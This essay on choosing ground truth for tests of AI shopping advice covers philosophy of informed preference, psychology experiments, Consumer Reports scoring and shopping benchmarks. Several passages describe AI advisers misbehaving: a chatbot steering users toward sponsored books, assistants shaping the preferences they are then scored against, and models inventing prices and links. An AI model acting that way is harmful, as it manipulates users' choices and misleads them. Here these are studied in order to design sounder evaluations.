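Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want with complete information. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how these full-information accounts developed. The simplest view, that something is good for me if I desire it, fails for someone who wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects. A better version asks what they would desire if they knew all about the drug. But they would also need to know the alternatives, understand the information, have experienced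 what each option is like, and reason well about how to reach their goals. By then they may have changed so much that their wishes no longer suit the person they were. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and now wants to work on complicated problems.

The philosopher Peter Railton's 1986 solution treats the informed self as an adviser. What is good for the student is what their fully informed self would want them to want in their actual situation. An informed self that had mastered video editing might want B for itself but recommend A to a student who will never edit a video. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed this version to avoid the conditional fallacy, which here means overlooking that becoming informed can change what a person needs. For example, a laptop review is useful to the student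 but not to their fully informed self.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argued that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, reconstructs the argument. The informed self has to know what each possible life is like to compare them, so we can suppose it lives through them all. If it remembers the earlier lives, it cannot experience a later one as someone who had lived only that life would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its separate verdicts may conflict.

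Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explained in a review. One is that people may not care what their informed selves want. The informed self needs empathy to understand how a tactless remark hurts a friend, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by its advice. The other is that some choices change the person who makes them. To appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of indifference to them, the informed self would need a personality so changeable that it had no settled point of view from which to prefer either.

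Norlin contrasts such choices with one between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves the eater's tastes as they were. Most purchases are more like the ice cream. The student can find out what it is like to carry A or to work on B without becoming a different person, although buying a piano might change the buyer. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, so they do not rule out an account based on what people would want if they knew as much as they could. A considered preference is a modest version of this, because it requires only a real person with specified facts and a specified time to think.

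Someone still has to specify the conditions under which a preference counts as considered, and David Enoch's objection to idealised preferences is relevant to that choice. Changing a watch's battery can make the watch more accurate only because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If people's preferences are what make an option good for them, Enoch argues, it is unclear why anyone should improve those preferences first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information makes a preference apply to the option as it really is. To find out someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester can take all these precautions without assuming that a particular flavour should win.

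An experimenter can apply the same principle to laptops. A week's wait, an accurate list of specifications and a chance to carry both machines all help the student understand the options, and the experimenter can set these conditions without knowing which laptop the student will prefer.

### The standard closest to the proposals

Factored cognition and debate both aim at something like a considered preference. Ought wanted its models to take steps that people would endorse after deliberation, not to copy everyday reasoning, because splitting thought into explicit steps necessarily changes how people think.

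*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". In the article's account, an AI system would be aligned if it gave the answer a person would give after having their biases pointed out, with access to all the world's knowledge and as long as they liked to think. The article calls this state reflective equilibrium. It closely resembles the fully informed self. The article expresses doubt that it is well defined for real people, and quotes the economist Robert Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity inside an error-prone psychological shell. Removing the errors might therefore not leave a set of true preferences.

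The article also suggests delaying and gathering more information when reflection does not settle the matter. Shoppers can often do this. The student, for example, may be able to keep the old laptop for another month. An answer key based on considered preferences should therefore accept "wait" if the asker would endorse it.

### A target that depends on the deliberation

This standard is partly circular. In Ought's 2018 presentation, Stuhlmüller called it a "weird loop" because the aim is to automate and improve deliberation, but the right answer is partly whatever people endorse after deliberating. If the system helps them deliberate, it also helps set the standard for its own answers.

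Stuhlmüller thought the loop might be useful in training. A person who deliberates with the system's help may reach a better verdict than the system could alone, and that verdict can serve as a target for the next version. The next version then helps people reach still better verdicts, so the target remains better than what the system could produce alone. He compared this to self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

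In a test, however, the loop can hide a failure. Suppose one assistant starts every conversation about laptops by asking about travel, and another starts by asking about speed. An undecided student would settle on A after talking to the first and on B after talking to the second. If researchers score each assistant against the preference it helped to form, both get full marks, even though they led the same student to different answers. Training on those scores would reinforce both habits. The loop does less harm when an asker has firm needs, because both conversations should lead to the same laptop.

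### An attempt to collect slow judgments

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Oxford and Ought tried to find out whether AI models could predict what people would think after deliberating. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people and wanted to use fast judgments to help predict slow ones. In one task, Fermi comparisons, people made rough estimates to decide which of two quantities was larger. In the other, they judged whether political statements were true and could search the web.

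| | Fermi comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Is it less than 371 miles by road from London to Amsterdam? | Did a named congressman vote to spend $3 billion on an unwanted jet engine? |
| Time for the fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium judgment | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow judgment | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
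| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

Participants gave a probability that each statement was true. If h(q, u) is the slow judgment of person u on question q, and ĥ(q, u) is the model's prediction of it, the model's score is the average of

[h(q, u) − ĥ(q, u)]²

over judgments that the researchers held back from training. Lower scores are better. Predicting 50% every time scored 0.138 on the Fermi questions and 0.137 on the political ones. The best method without access to the right answers scored 0.098 and 0.123. It was a simple statistical model that ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person.

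Evans and colleagues also tested a method that was given the correct answers and predicted that everyone would be completely certain of them. It scored 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than predicting 50% every time, because people were often uncertain or wrong. Even on factual questions, predicting the truth is different from predicting someone's considered judgment.

In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides about the project, Evans says the team was ultimately interested in slow judgments that depend on preferences and are not objectively true or false. They chose factual tasks because having the right answers made certain experiments possible. They also tried asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work. As with a purchase question, the answer depends on who asks. Too few volunteers took part for the team to report results.

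The team concluded that even its factual dataset was unlikely to be a good test. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and they could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate. The questions varied widely in difficulty, but there were too few for the models to learn which were hard.

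### Slow judgments about purchases

An experiment on purchases would face the same problems, and some would be worse. It would need questions on which a few days of thought make a difference. Almost everyone shown B and C side by side will choose B at once, so that question can't be used to test the effect of deliberation. The choice between A and B is more useful, because research can reveal how much the student will travel or what software they will need.

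Researchers ask about preferences because people differ, so they must distinguish those differences from noise. In the 2018 study, half the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer, and Evans and colleagues recommended collecting substantially more data per person. People seldom buy laptops, but one asker could compare several pairs of laptops, or answer questions about headphones and backpacks as well. Evans and colleagues also suggested collecting richer responses than a probability, such as a written review. For a purchase, this could include a ranking of the options and a note of which facts would change the asker's mind.

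Time and money limit how many considered judgments anyone can collect. If a considered judgment takes two hours and a first reaction takes 30 seconds, 100 hours of participants' time yields 50 considered judgments or 12,000 first reactions. The researchers proposed combining them, for example by collecting 40 considered judgments and 2,400 first reactions in the same 100 hours. A model could then learn when the two usually agree. But first reactions are the easiest for a good sales pitch to change, so a model that relied on them could make the same mistakes as a naive shopper.

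Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they use it. Participants could answer before the time ran out, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds. In an earlier pilot described in Evans's slides, participants mostly used much less than the time available. When judging political statements in that pilot, people moved from one side of 50% to the other in 12% of cases when the total time allowed rose from 20 to 60 seconds, 11% when it rose to 180 seconds and 5% when it rose to 540 seconds. A purchase experiment could also keep offering more time until few askers changed their choice. It would need to record how askers used the time, because they might keep the same choice only because they had stopped thinking about it.

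Researchers also can't pay participants for accuracy, as they can with factual questions, because a purchase question has no answer key. They could instead give some randomly chosen participants the laptop they said they preferred, so that everyone has a reason to choose carefully.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Deliberation may not improve a preference, particularly if people have to explain themselves. In the first of two experiments in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and judged strawberry jams. Some analysed why they felt as they did about each jam before judging them. According to a teaching protocol that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel prepared for JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the five jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among 45 brands in *Consumer Reports*, which relied on seven trained tasters.

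Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who simply tasted the jams. The correlation between the experts' ratings and those of the students who simply tasted was 0.55, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which relays a popular account by the science writer Jonah Lehrer.

The second experiment, with 243 students choosing college courses, is closer to a question tree. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. If the same is true of choosing laptops, asking the student to score 12 attributes could blur a real preference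 for A.

Disagreeing with experts is not necessarily a mistake, since a person may like a different jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and ran an experiment that judged choices by people's own later satisfaction instead. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three of humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university and main subject. Everyone rated the posters and then, as a surprise, could take one home. They chose in private from rolled-up copies.

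| | Wrote about other things | Analysed their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction scores combine answers about whether students still had the poster, had hung it up, planned to keep it, liked it and would sell it cheaply. The scale is standardised, so zero is the average. Both groups liked their posters about equally when they chose them, so a researcher who asked them straight away would have missed the difference.

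Wilson and colleagues think the attractions of the humorous posters were easier to put into words. Students who analysed their reasons gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. The students then adopted the opinion their reasons implied, but their usual tastes returned once the poster was on the wall. Students who had taken fewer art courses seemed to suffer more from analysing their reasons.

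This directly challenges using considered preferences as ground truth, but the experiment was small. The researchers reached only 40 students for the follow-up, only six of whom had analysed their reasons and chosen a humorous poster. They could not show that choosing a humorous poster caused the lower satisfaction. They also didn't test anything like a week of research. Students thought about their reasons briefly, although another study by the same group found that four sessions changed people's attitudes about as much as one.

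The effect should also depend on the product. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people can explain fairly well why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most of them are the actual ones. A laptop preference is harder to explain than that, but easier than a preference for a Monet painting. The student can explain why long battery life matters, but may struggle to say why one keyboard feels better than another. The psychologist Sieck likewise notes that explaining choices helps people with some tasks and hinders them with others.

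Experimenters could reduce the risk by letting the asker handle both laptops and choose before writing any explanation. This is harder within factored cognition, which depends on making reasons explicit. A tree of written subquestions tends to give more influence to whatever the asker can easily put into words.

### Decision aids and choices that fit people's values

Deliberation looks better in trials of patient decision aids. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the treatment options and their likely results, and helps patients work out which results matter most to them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has combined many randomised trials of these aids and found that people who used them knew more about their options, judged the risks more accurately and were more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their stated values.

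This need not contradict the jam and poster experiments. Those students had already tasted every jam or seen every poster, so they had no important facts left to learn. Patients often don't know how likely a complication is, and they can't find out by consulting their feelings. Patients using the aids also consider how much each result matters to them, which is different from explaining why they like a picture. A laptop buyer needs facts about battery life and software as well as a feel for the keyboard, so both kinds of evidence are relevant.

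Decision-aid research also provides a way to measure whether a choice fits the person. The health researcher Karen Sepucha and her colleagues measure decision quality by looking both at how much patients know and at whether their treatment matches their goals. In one method, patients rate the importance of goals such as relieving pain or avoiding surgery. Researchers then fit a statistical model that predicts treatment from these ratings. With ratings g₁ to gₙ, the predicted probability of surgery is

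P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁g₁ + … + bₙgₙ

and the values b₀ to bₙ come from the data. Surgery counts as a match for a patient if P is above 0.5. For laptops, a model might give B a probability of 0.8 for someone who cares a great deal about speed and little about portability, and buying B would then count as a match.

The model's weakness is that it learns from what people chose. If sales staff had pushed B on every customer in the data, b₀ would be higher and B would count as a match for people whom it did not suit. A researcher could avoid this by calculating the best laptop from each asker's stated weights, but people's stated weights can conflict with their choices, as Slovic's road-safety example showed. A version of Stuhlmüller's loop also arises if the same aid helps people state their values and then choose, because the aid can improve the match by changing the values. Researchers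 should therefore record the values both before and after the asker sees any advice.

### Influence that askers do not notice

An adviser can change what people choose without saying anything they would object to. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 61.2% of the people who used the chatbot that promoted sponsored books chose one, compared with about 20% expected by chance, so the promotion must have changed the choices of at least 41% of them. They chose during a single session, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect would have remained after a week of reflection.

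People can't reliably report whether an adviser changed their minds. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the one they had rejected as if it were their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the pair was as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half. The researchers call this choice blindness.

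*Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students for a year as they looked for jobs and found that they believed their preferences had been more consistent than their earlier answers showed. A laptop buyer who says "I always wanted the light one" may also be misremembering, so the experimenter needs a written record of the buyer's preferences from before the advice.

A neutral experimenter could also influence people without their noticing. If the fact sheet lists battery life first and describes it in the most detail, the student may give it more weight. Two people with different favourites could check the fact sheet before the experiment begins, which would at least expose an obvious slant.

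### Three checks on a considered preference

The simplest check is to ask the same question again after a delay. Suppose the student names the better-suited laptop with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent. The probability that they agree is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

If 82% of askers give the same answer twice, then p is 0.9. Now suppose an adviser recommends the better-suited laptop with probability q. The recommendation will match the asker's recorded answer with probability

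(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

With p = 0.9, a perfect adviser matches 90% of the recorded answers and a coin flip matches 50%. Roughly 20 askers per group would usually be enough to tell them apart, compared with about 250 in the earlier example that used owners' satisfaction ratings.

Real answers are not independent, however. Askers may remember what they said, and choosing can itself change what they like. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment with 39 students in which such changes in ratings of holiday destinations were still present three years later, so a long delay does not solve the problem.

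One remedy is to question some askers on both occasions and others only on the second. If the groups answer differently on the second occasion, the first question probably changed people's preferences. The experimenter could also tell askers that their first answer is provisional, since the students in Gilbert and Ebert's study grew fonder of their choices mainly when they could not reverse them.

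A second check is to vary the order of the arguments, so that a randomly selected half of the askers hear the case for A first and the rest hear the case for B first. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second choose A, the order decides the answer for at least about 20% of askers, apart from sampling error. The true share could be higher, because some people may favour whatever they hear first and others whatever they hear last. These effects offset each other, so even identical results would not prove that order had no effect. Asking each person again later with the order reversed would help identify the askers whose answers depend on it, although they would no longer be hearing the arguments for the first time.

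The most important check is to have the asker reflect without the system under test. The student would get a neutral fact sheet, try both laptops, take a week to think and record a choice. This choice would be the answer key, and recording it first would prevent the system from changing it. An AI adviser, a debate or a question tree would then answer the same question from a description of the student's needs, with another person as the judge.

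This protects the test from persuasion but can penalise useful advice. If the system discovers that only B runs the statistics program, it will recommend B and lose a point, because the student chose A without knowing this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a form of question that could help, in which researchers ask whether someone prefers A or B in light of a particular argument. After the system has answered, someone unconnected with it could check any new fact, add it to the sheet in neutral words and ask the student to choose again.

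If the student switches to B, the researcher should correct the answer key. But if the student switches only after reading the system's own description of the same fact, the wording probably caused the switch, and the researcher should keep A as the answer.

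## Expert reviews as ground truth

Later satisfaction and considered preferences both have to come from the asker, who may take months to report back, follow an adviser's lead or know nothing about the statistics program. A product-testing laboratory avoids most of these problems. It may have already measured laptops A and B, and an adviser can't influence its measurements. But the testers don't know the student, so to turn their measurements into a verdict, they have to decide for themselves how much battery life matters compared with speed.

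### How Consumer Reports reaches a score

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation, tests products and surveys its members about the ones they own. It combines the results into one Overall Score, which its *2021 Buying Guide* presents as a way to make choosing easier. According to *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars*, the organisation runs more than 50 tests and evaluations on every vehicle it buys.

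The definitions below come from Consumer Reports' *Buying Guide 2026*, and the limits on each component from a copy of its *Rating Methods* page.

| Component | What it measures | Largest share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | How well the product performs | 100% |
| Data security and privacy | Tests of some internet-connected products | 40% |
| Predicted reliability | How likely a brand's new models are to break or develop problems, based on member surveys | 20% |
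| Owner satisfaction | The share of surveyed members who are extremely likely to recommend the product or buy it again | 5% |

Consumer Reports sets the percentages separately for each category, based on technical considerations and consumers' priorities. For example, reliability matters more for large appliances because people depend on them every day. The score is a weighted sum like the laptop one, except that the testers choose the weights.

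Two invented washing machines show how much depends on that choice.

| | Lab tests | Reliability | Satisfaction | Score at 75%, 20% and 5% | Score at 95%, 0% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Machine 2 | 74 | 80 | 60 | 74.5 | 73.3 |

A family that expects to keep the machine for ten years should probably buy Machine 2. A tenant who will leave it behind next summer has little reason to care about reliability and should buy Machine 1. Both can use the same test results, but only the family can use the first overall score. The lab figure may contain similar choices, such as how much weight to give quiet running relative to cleaning.

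Consumer Reports will not recommend a model from a brand with Poor or Fair predicted reliability, however well that model does in the lab. Unlike a weight, this rule prevents a high test score from making up for frequent breakdowns, but it might exclude a machine the tenant would be happy with.

Using the overall score as an answer key could reward the wrong adviser. Suppose a magazine ranks laptop A above laptop B, but out of 100 buyers, 60 should buy A and 40 should buy B. An adviser who recommends A to everybody scores 100%, while one who gives each person the right laptop scores 60%. An adviser with web access could also score 100% by looking up the ranking.

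### Amazon's stars and the testers' scores

The choice between expert scores and buyers' ratings would matter less to an experimenter if the two usually agreed. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared them for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms. They chose "vertically differentiated" categories, where buyers broadly agree about what makes one product better than another, so expert scores should be most useful. The analysis included 344,157 Amazon ratings, according to The Fiscal Times.

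The agreement was poor. When two products had different average ratings, the one with more stars had the better Consumer Reports score only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder (2016), the researchers' university. Guessing would give 50%. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a probability P that they put two products in the same order corresponds to a correlation of

r = sin(π(P − 0.5))

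which is about 0.22 when P is 0.57. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Part of the explanation is that many products had too few ratings for their averages to be reliable. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars and one car seat deserves 0.2 stars more than another, the better seat will have the higher average only about 70% of the time with 20 ratings each, but almost always with 500 each. The dataset had about 270 ratings per product overall, but a few very popular products could account for most of them, leaving many products with only a handful.

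Small samples would add random error, but De Langhe and colleagues also found a consistent bias. Expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their Consumer Reports scores could explain. Price predicted the test scores better than the star ratings did. Buyers may have expected more from a famous brand and partly seen what they expected. In a TED article, De Langhe gives the example of a $300 car seat that scored significantly worse than a $50 one on crash protection and ease of use.

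A low correlation cannot show which of the two measures is wrong. *Imperfect Progress*, a published commentary on the study, argues that user reviews often greatly help people estimate quality. It adds that buyers decide for themselves how to combine reviews with other sources, and that only a small minority use Consumer Reports. Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, reproduced the weak agreement but put "objective" in quotation marks when describing what Consumer Reports measures. They also examined whether the agreement depends on a product's age, and which measure better predicts sales.

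Sales wouldn't settle the matter, because shoppers see the star ratings before they buy. Resale prices are better evidence, since a used product's quality has had time to show. The star ratings did not predict resale prices, and The Fiscal Times reports that they did poorly compared with Consumer Reports scores. This suggests that Consumer Reports' laboratory tests measure something buyers in general will pay for, although some used-product buyers may have read the same test reports. The comparison still doesn't show which product suits a particular person.

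Laboratories and owners may also disagree legitimately, because they learn different things about a product. Few parents find out how well a car seat protects a child in a crash, so on that point an experimenter should trust the laboratory over any number of satisfied owners. But an owner who fits the seat into a small car every morning knows how hard that is, and the laboratory may not have tested it.

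### Car owners and road tests

Consumer Reports makes a similar comparison for cars in *Which Brands Make the Best Cars?* (2026), which lists each brand's road-test score beside its owner-satisfaction score. Both count toward the overall score, along with reliability and safety. The first three brands did well on both road tests and owner satisfaction.

| Brand | Overall score | Road-test score | Predicted reliability | Owner satisfaction |
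|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru | 82 | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| BMW | 82 | 89 | 3 | 4 |
| Porsche | 79 | 84 | 4 | 4 |

Three brands at the top of a list are too similar to show much. In another recent edition, Infiniti ranked tenth overall with a satisfaction score of 1, while Mini ranked eleventh with a 4. Across the top eleven brands in that edition, the correlation between better overall rank and higher satisfaction was only about 0.3, even though satisfaction is part of the overall score. The correlation across all brands could well be higher, because these eleven were all near the top.

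A fair comparison would use figures for individual models, because a brand's average can hide large differences between its cars. Owners also choose their own cars. Someone who buys a Mini presumably wanted a small car with a firm ride, and might have been unhappy with the top-ranked car. So Mini owners can be highly satisfied even if the overall score is mediocre, and you can't tell from either figure whether the next person who asks should buy one.

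### Wine drinkers who don't know the price

Experts' idea of a good wine may itself be a matter of taste. Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment had the same problem, because it used trained tasters' ratings as its standard. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, in which 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine from 1 (bad) to 4 (great) before discussing it. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course, and the study calls them experts.

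The researchers fitted a straight line for each group, where P is the price in dollars:

- Non-experts: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 ln P
- Experts: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 ln P

| | Predicted rating of a $10 wine | Predicted rating of a $100 wine |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Experts | 2.10 | 2.30 |

On a 100-point scale, a wine that costs ten times as much would score about four points lower with non-experts and seven points higher with experts. The two groups' predicted scores cross at $25.70. Given a $10 bottle and a $100 bottle, an answer key based on the experts' tastes would therefore mark the $100 bottle as the right choice for an ordinary drinker, who would probably enjoy it slightly less.

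These differences are small, since price and training together explained about half of one percent of the variation in people's ratings. The experts' preference for expensive wine was also statistically uncertain (p = 0.095), although the contrast between the two groups was clearer. It is safer to conclude that price is almost no help in predicting whether a particular drinker will like a wine.

Goldstein and colleagues tested price rather than critics' scores, but they describe earlier experiments by Weil that used critics' judgments. Weil picked pairs of vintages, one of which the critic Robert Parker had rated at least "excellent" and the other no better than "average". Tasters got three glasses, two of them filled with the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even those who could tell the wines apart were about equally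 likely to prefer either vintage. In a later experiment, about half the tasters found the odd glass, and only half of those could match a critic's description to the right wine.

Experts may also disagree with each other. Goldstein and colleagues cite Quandt, who argued in 2007 that many wine ratings convey no information and that experts show little agreement. If he is right, the answer key would depend on which critic the experimenter hired.

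### Marking schemes for AI shopping advice

In recent tests of AI shopping assistants, experts write a rubric for each shopping request, listing what a good reply should contain, rather than publishing one ranking for everybody. Another AI model usually checks the reply against each item. This resembles factored evaluation, since a question such as "Does the laptop have 512 GB of storage?" could go to a separate judge who knows nothing else about the request.

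*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) comes from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade tests for AI. The index's 47 experts included personal shoppers and shopping-magazine editors. The main test has 400 hidden cases, 100 of them about shopping, and many include a short description of the person asking. In one published example, a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, wants to help his brother replace a broken gaming computer. He has a budget of $800 and asks for two laptops that can run *Total War: Warhammer 2* without lag and have at least 512 GB of storage.

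The expert turned this into nine pass-or-fail items. "Without lag" became a minimum benchmark score of 5,954 for the graphics card and 5,238 for the processor. The price limit is a "hurdle", so a reply that breaks it scores zero for the whole task. After that, each item earns

- +1 if the reply meets it and, where the claim needs a source, the web pages support it
- 0 if the reply does not meet it
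- −1 if the reply appears to meet it but the web pages do not support the claim

The final score is the total divided by the number of items. A reply that gets seven items right but invents the two benchmark scores would receive (7 − 2) ÷ 9, or 56%.

This scheme handles strict requirements well but trade-offs badly. The concierge has little money and asked for cheap options, but a $500 laptop scores no higher than a $799 one if both pass the other items. The adviser gets no credit for working out how much performance the concierge would give up to save $300.

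OpenAI's o3 Pro had the best shopping score in November 2025, at 45.4%. GPT-5.1 scored 44.7%, too close to say which was better. Much of the difficulty was in getting facts right. GPT-5.1 passed 82% of the items about how many products to recommend but scored only 23% on prices and 15% on purchase links, where models lost points for inventing details. Those models are now old, and *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor's current list of tests, no longer includes the index.

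Mercor's experts also had to make the requests less natural. They first wrote simple prompts, but the models often left out links and prices that the experts expected, so Mercor added instructions stating these expectations. It acknowledges that real users don't write down all their priorities, and suggests letting those priorities emerge over a longer conversation.

For *ShoppingComp*, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked 35 experts to help build 145 tasks about real products. Their rubrics translate needs into checkable attributes. A rice cooker "suitable for a family of three to four", for example, becomes one that holds around 3 litres, which suits most families but is too small for one with very big eaters. Annotators then look for products that pass every item. For a gaming mouse, they found 34 candidates, of which only three qualified.

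The researchers removed questions with more than ten valid products and those that most AI systems answered correctly. This makes the test more difficult and easier to mark, but it removes many of the questions whose answers would depend on taste. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.82%.

One of the measures in *ShoppingComp* shows why hurdles are useful. It scores each recommended product by the fraction of rubric items it satisfies, then averages the scores. If laptop A met four of the student's five requirements but could not run the statistics program, it would score 0.8 even though the student could not use it.

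*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in handling unstated needs. It uses 169 cases from real commercial shopping conversations, with dates attached, and experts wrote 1,328 marking criteria for them. In one case, the deadline for a gift has already passed, everything must fit in one bag, and the shopper's feeding plan for a baby is unknown. A reply loses marks if it guesses the plan and earns them if it leaves it open or gives conditional advice. Replies are not scored by whether they name particular products, because open-ended needs have no single correct set of products.

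The criteria fall into three groups. "Core" covers what any acceptable reply must do, "Excellence" rewards more helpful comparisons and priorities, and "Safety" covers risks specific to the case. The table gives average pass rates over three runs for the models with the highest Core and Excellence scores.

| Model | Core | Excellence | Leaving unknown needs open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.9% | 29.6% | 96.2% |
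| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 39.8% | 91.2% |

Current models rarely assume a need that the shopper has not confirmed. Such assumptions made up only 6.3% of Core failures, while unsupported claims about a product made up 30.8% and unjustified claims that it would suit the shopper made up 22.1%. A sentence such as "this coat will keep you warm in Norway" can fail even if the coat's specifications are correct, because warmth also depends on the wearer.

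The experts based their standard for a good reply partly on excellent replies from conversations that ended in a completed order. This could favour advice that leads to a sale, which was the problem with Stuhlmüller's bookshop. The benchmark also does not measure whether shoppers liked what they bought.

*PACEShop* (2026) ties the marking more closely to a person. It pairs 1,132 requests with about 1,200 personas, labels each of its 22,600 records good or bad, and gives the type and location of any defect.

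Even when graders agree closely, the results still depend on the experts who wrote the criteria. In *CARTBench*, an expert agreed with 99.69% of the AI judge's decisions. For *ShoppingComp*, people agreed with the AI's checks of individual product requirements 81% of the time. Both figures measure agreement on whether a reply meets a criterion, not whether a second expert, or the shopper, would have written the same criteria.

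### Expert facts and the asker's weights

The obvious compromise, similar to the one in the Denver police dispute, is to let experts settle the facts and the asker supply the weights. For the laptops, the answer key would depend on each asker's weights instead of being "A" for everybody. The adviser who gives all 100 people the right laptop would score 100%, and the one who recommends A to everybody would score 60%.

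The experts should report that product A's battery runs for 11 hours and product B's for 5, not just give each battery a score out of 1. Suppose they do give scores, and the asker gives battery life a weight of 0.3.

| Scale the experts use | A's score | B's score | A's advantage after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 hours | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 4 to 11 hours, the worst and best laptops tested | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

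The battery hours and the stated weight are the same in both rows, but the second scale makes battery life count for much more. A student who says "battery is 30% of my decision" has not said which scale they mean. The experimenter should first show them the actual range and ask how much they would give up to get from 5 hours to 11.

The split works best for appliances and similar products. Testers can measure how much water a dishwasher uses or how long a battery lasts. These facts are the same for every buyer, and most people understand what a litre or an hour is worth to them. The tenant and the family could use the same washing-machine tests and still get different answers.

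This approach works even better for many safety questions, because the asker may not need to supply weights. In De Langhe's example, the $50 car seat protects better, is easier to use and costs less than the $300 one, so the $300 seat is a dominated option on those attributes. A parent would need another reason to buy it, such as the cheaper seat not fitting their car. When two seats do involve a trade-off, experts can first remove any that fail a minimum standard of protection, then leave the parent to choose between price and convenience.

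Wine is much harder because most drinkers cannot say how much acidity they would trade for a little more sugar, even though a chemist can measure sugar, acidity and alcohol. Weil's tasters could not reliably match a critic's description to the wine in the glass, so a drinker who asked for "more structure" might not recognise it. Even with correct facts from the expert, the asker would be close to guessing how much weight to give each one. A few facts would still help someone who dislikes sweet wine or has only $15.

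Novels pose another problem, because their important attributes are not really facts. An expert can report that a book is 600 pages long, is set in Lisbon and contains a murder. But whether it is funny is a judgement, and a critic who gives it 0.9 for humour has already applied their own taste. Splitting the question into humour, plot and style would produce three scores that all depend on the critic's taste.

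Even perfect expert judgement of each therapist would not be enough to choose one for a client. An expert can check the licence, fee, training and languages, and should rule out anybody unqualified, but how easily the client can talk to the therapist depends on both of them. The weighted sum gives each option a score v(x) that an expert could look up before the asker arrives. A therapist's score would have to be v(x, asker), and the client and therapist may need several sessions to discover it.

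## Experiments with assigned preferences or one clearly worse option

Expert measurements still have to be combined with the asker's weights, which the asker may not know. An experimenter can avoid asking for these weights by assigning needs to each participant and paying participants according to how well their choices meet those needs. The experimenter can also include an option that is worse than another for everybody, as laptop C is worse than B, and count how many people choose it.

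### Paying people to want something

The economist Vernon Smith developed the theory behind assigned preferences in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967. Smith (1976) called it induced value theory in *Experimental economics*. A plastic token is worth nothing to a participant, so an experimenter can give it any value by promising to buy it back for that amount.

Suppose a participant can redeem one token for $5, a second for another $3 and a third for another $1. If tokens cost $2 each, the participant should buy two, which bring in $8 and cost $4. In general, let R(q) be the redemption value of q tokens, p the price of each and u(m) how much the participant values m dollars. The participant wants to maximise

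u(R(q) − pq)

As long as u always rises with m, the best q maximizes R(q) − pq. The experimenter knows R and p, so they can compute the right answer without knowing anything else about u.

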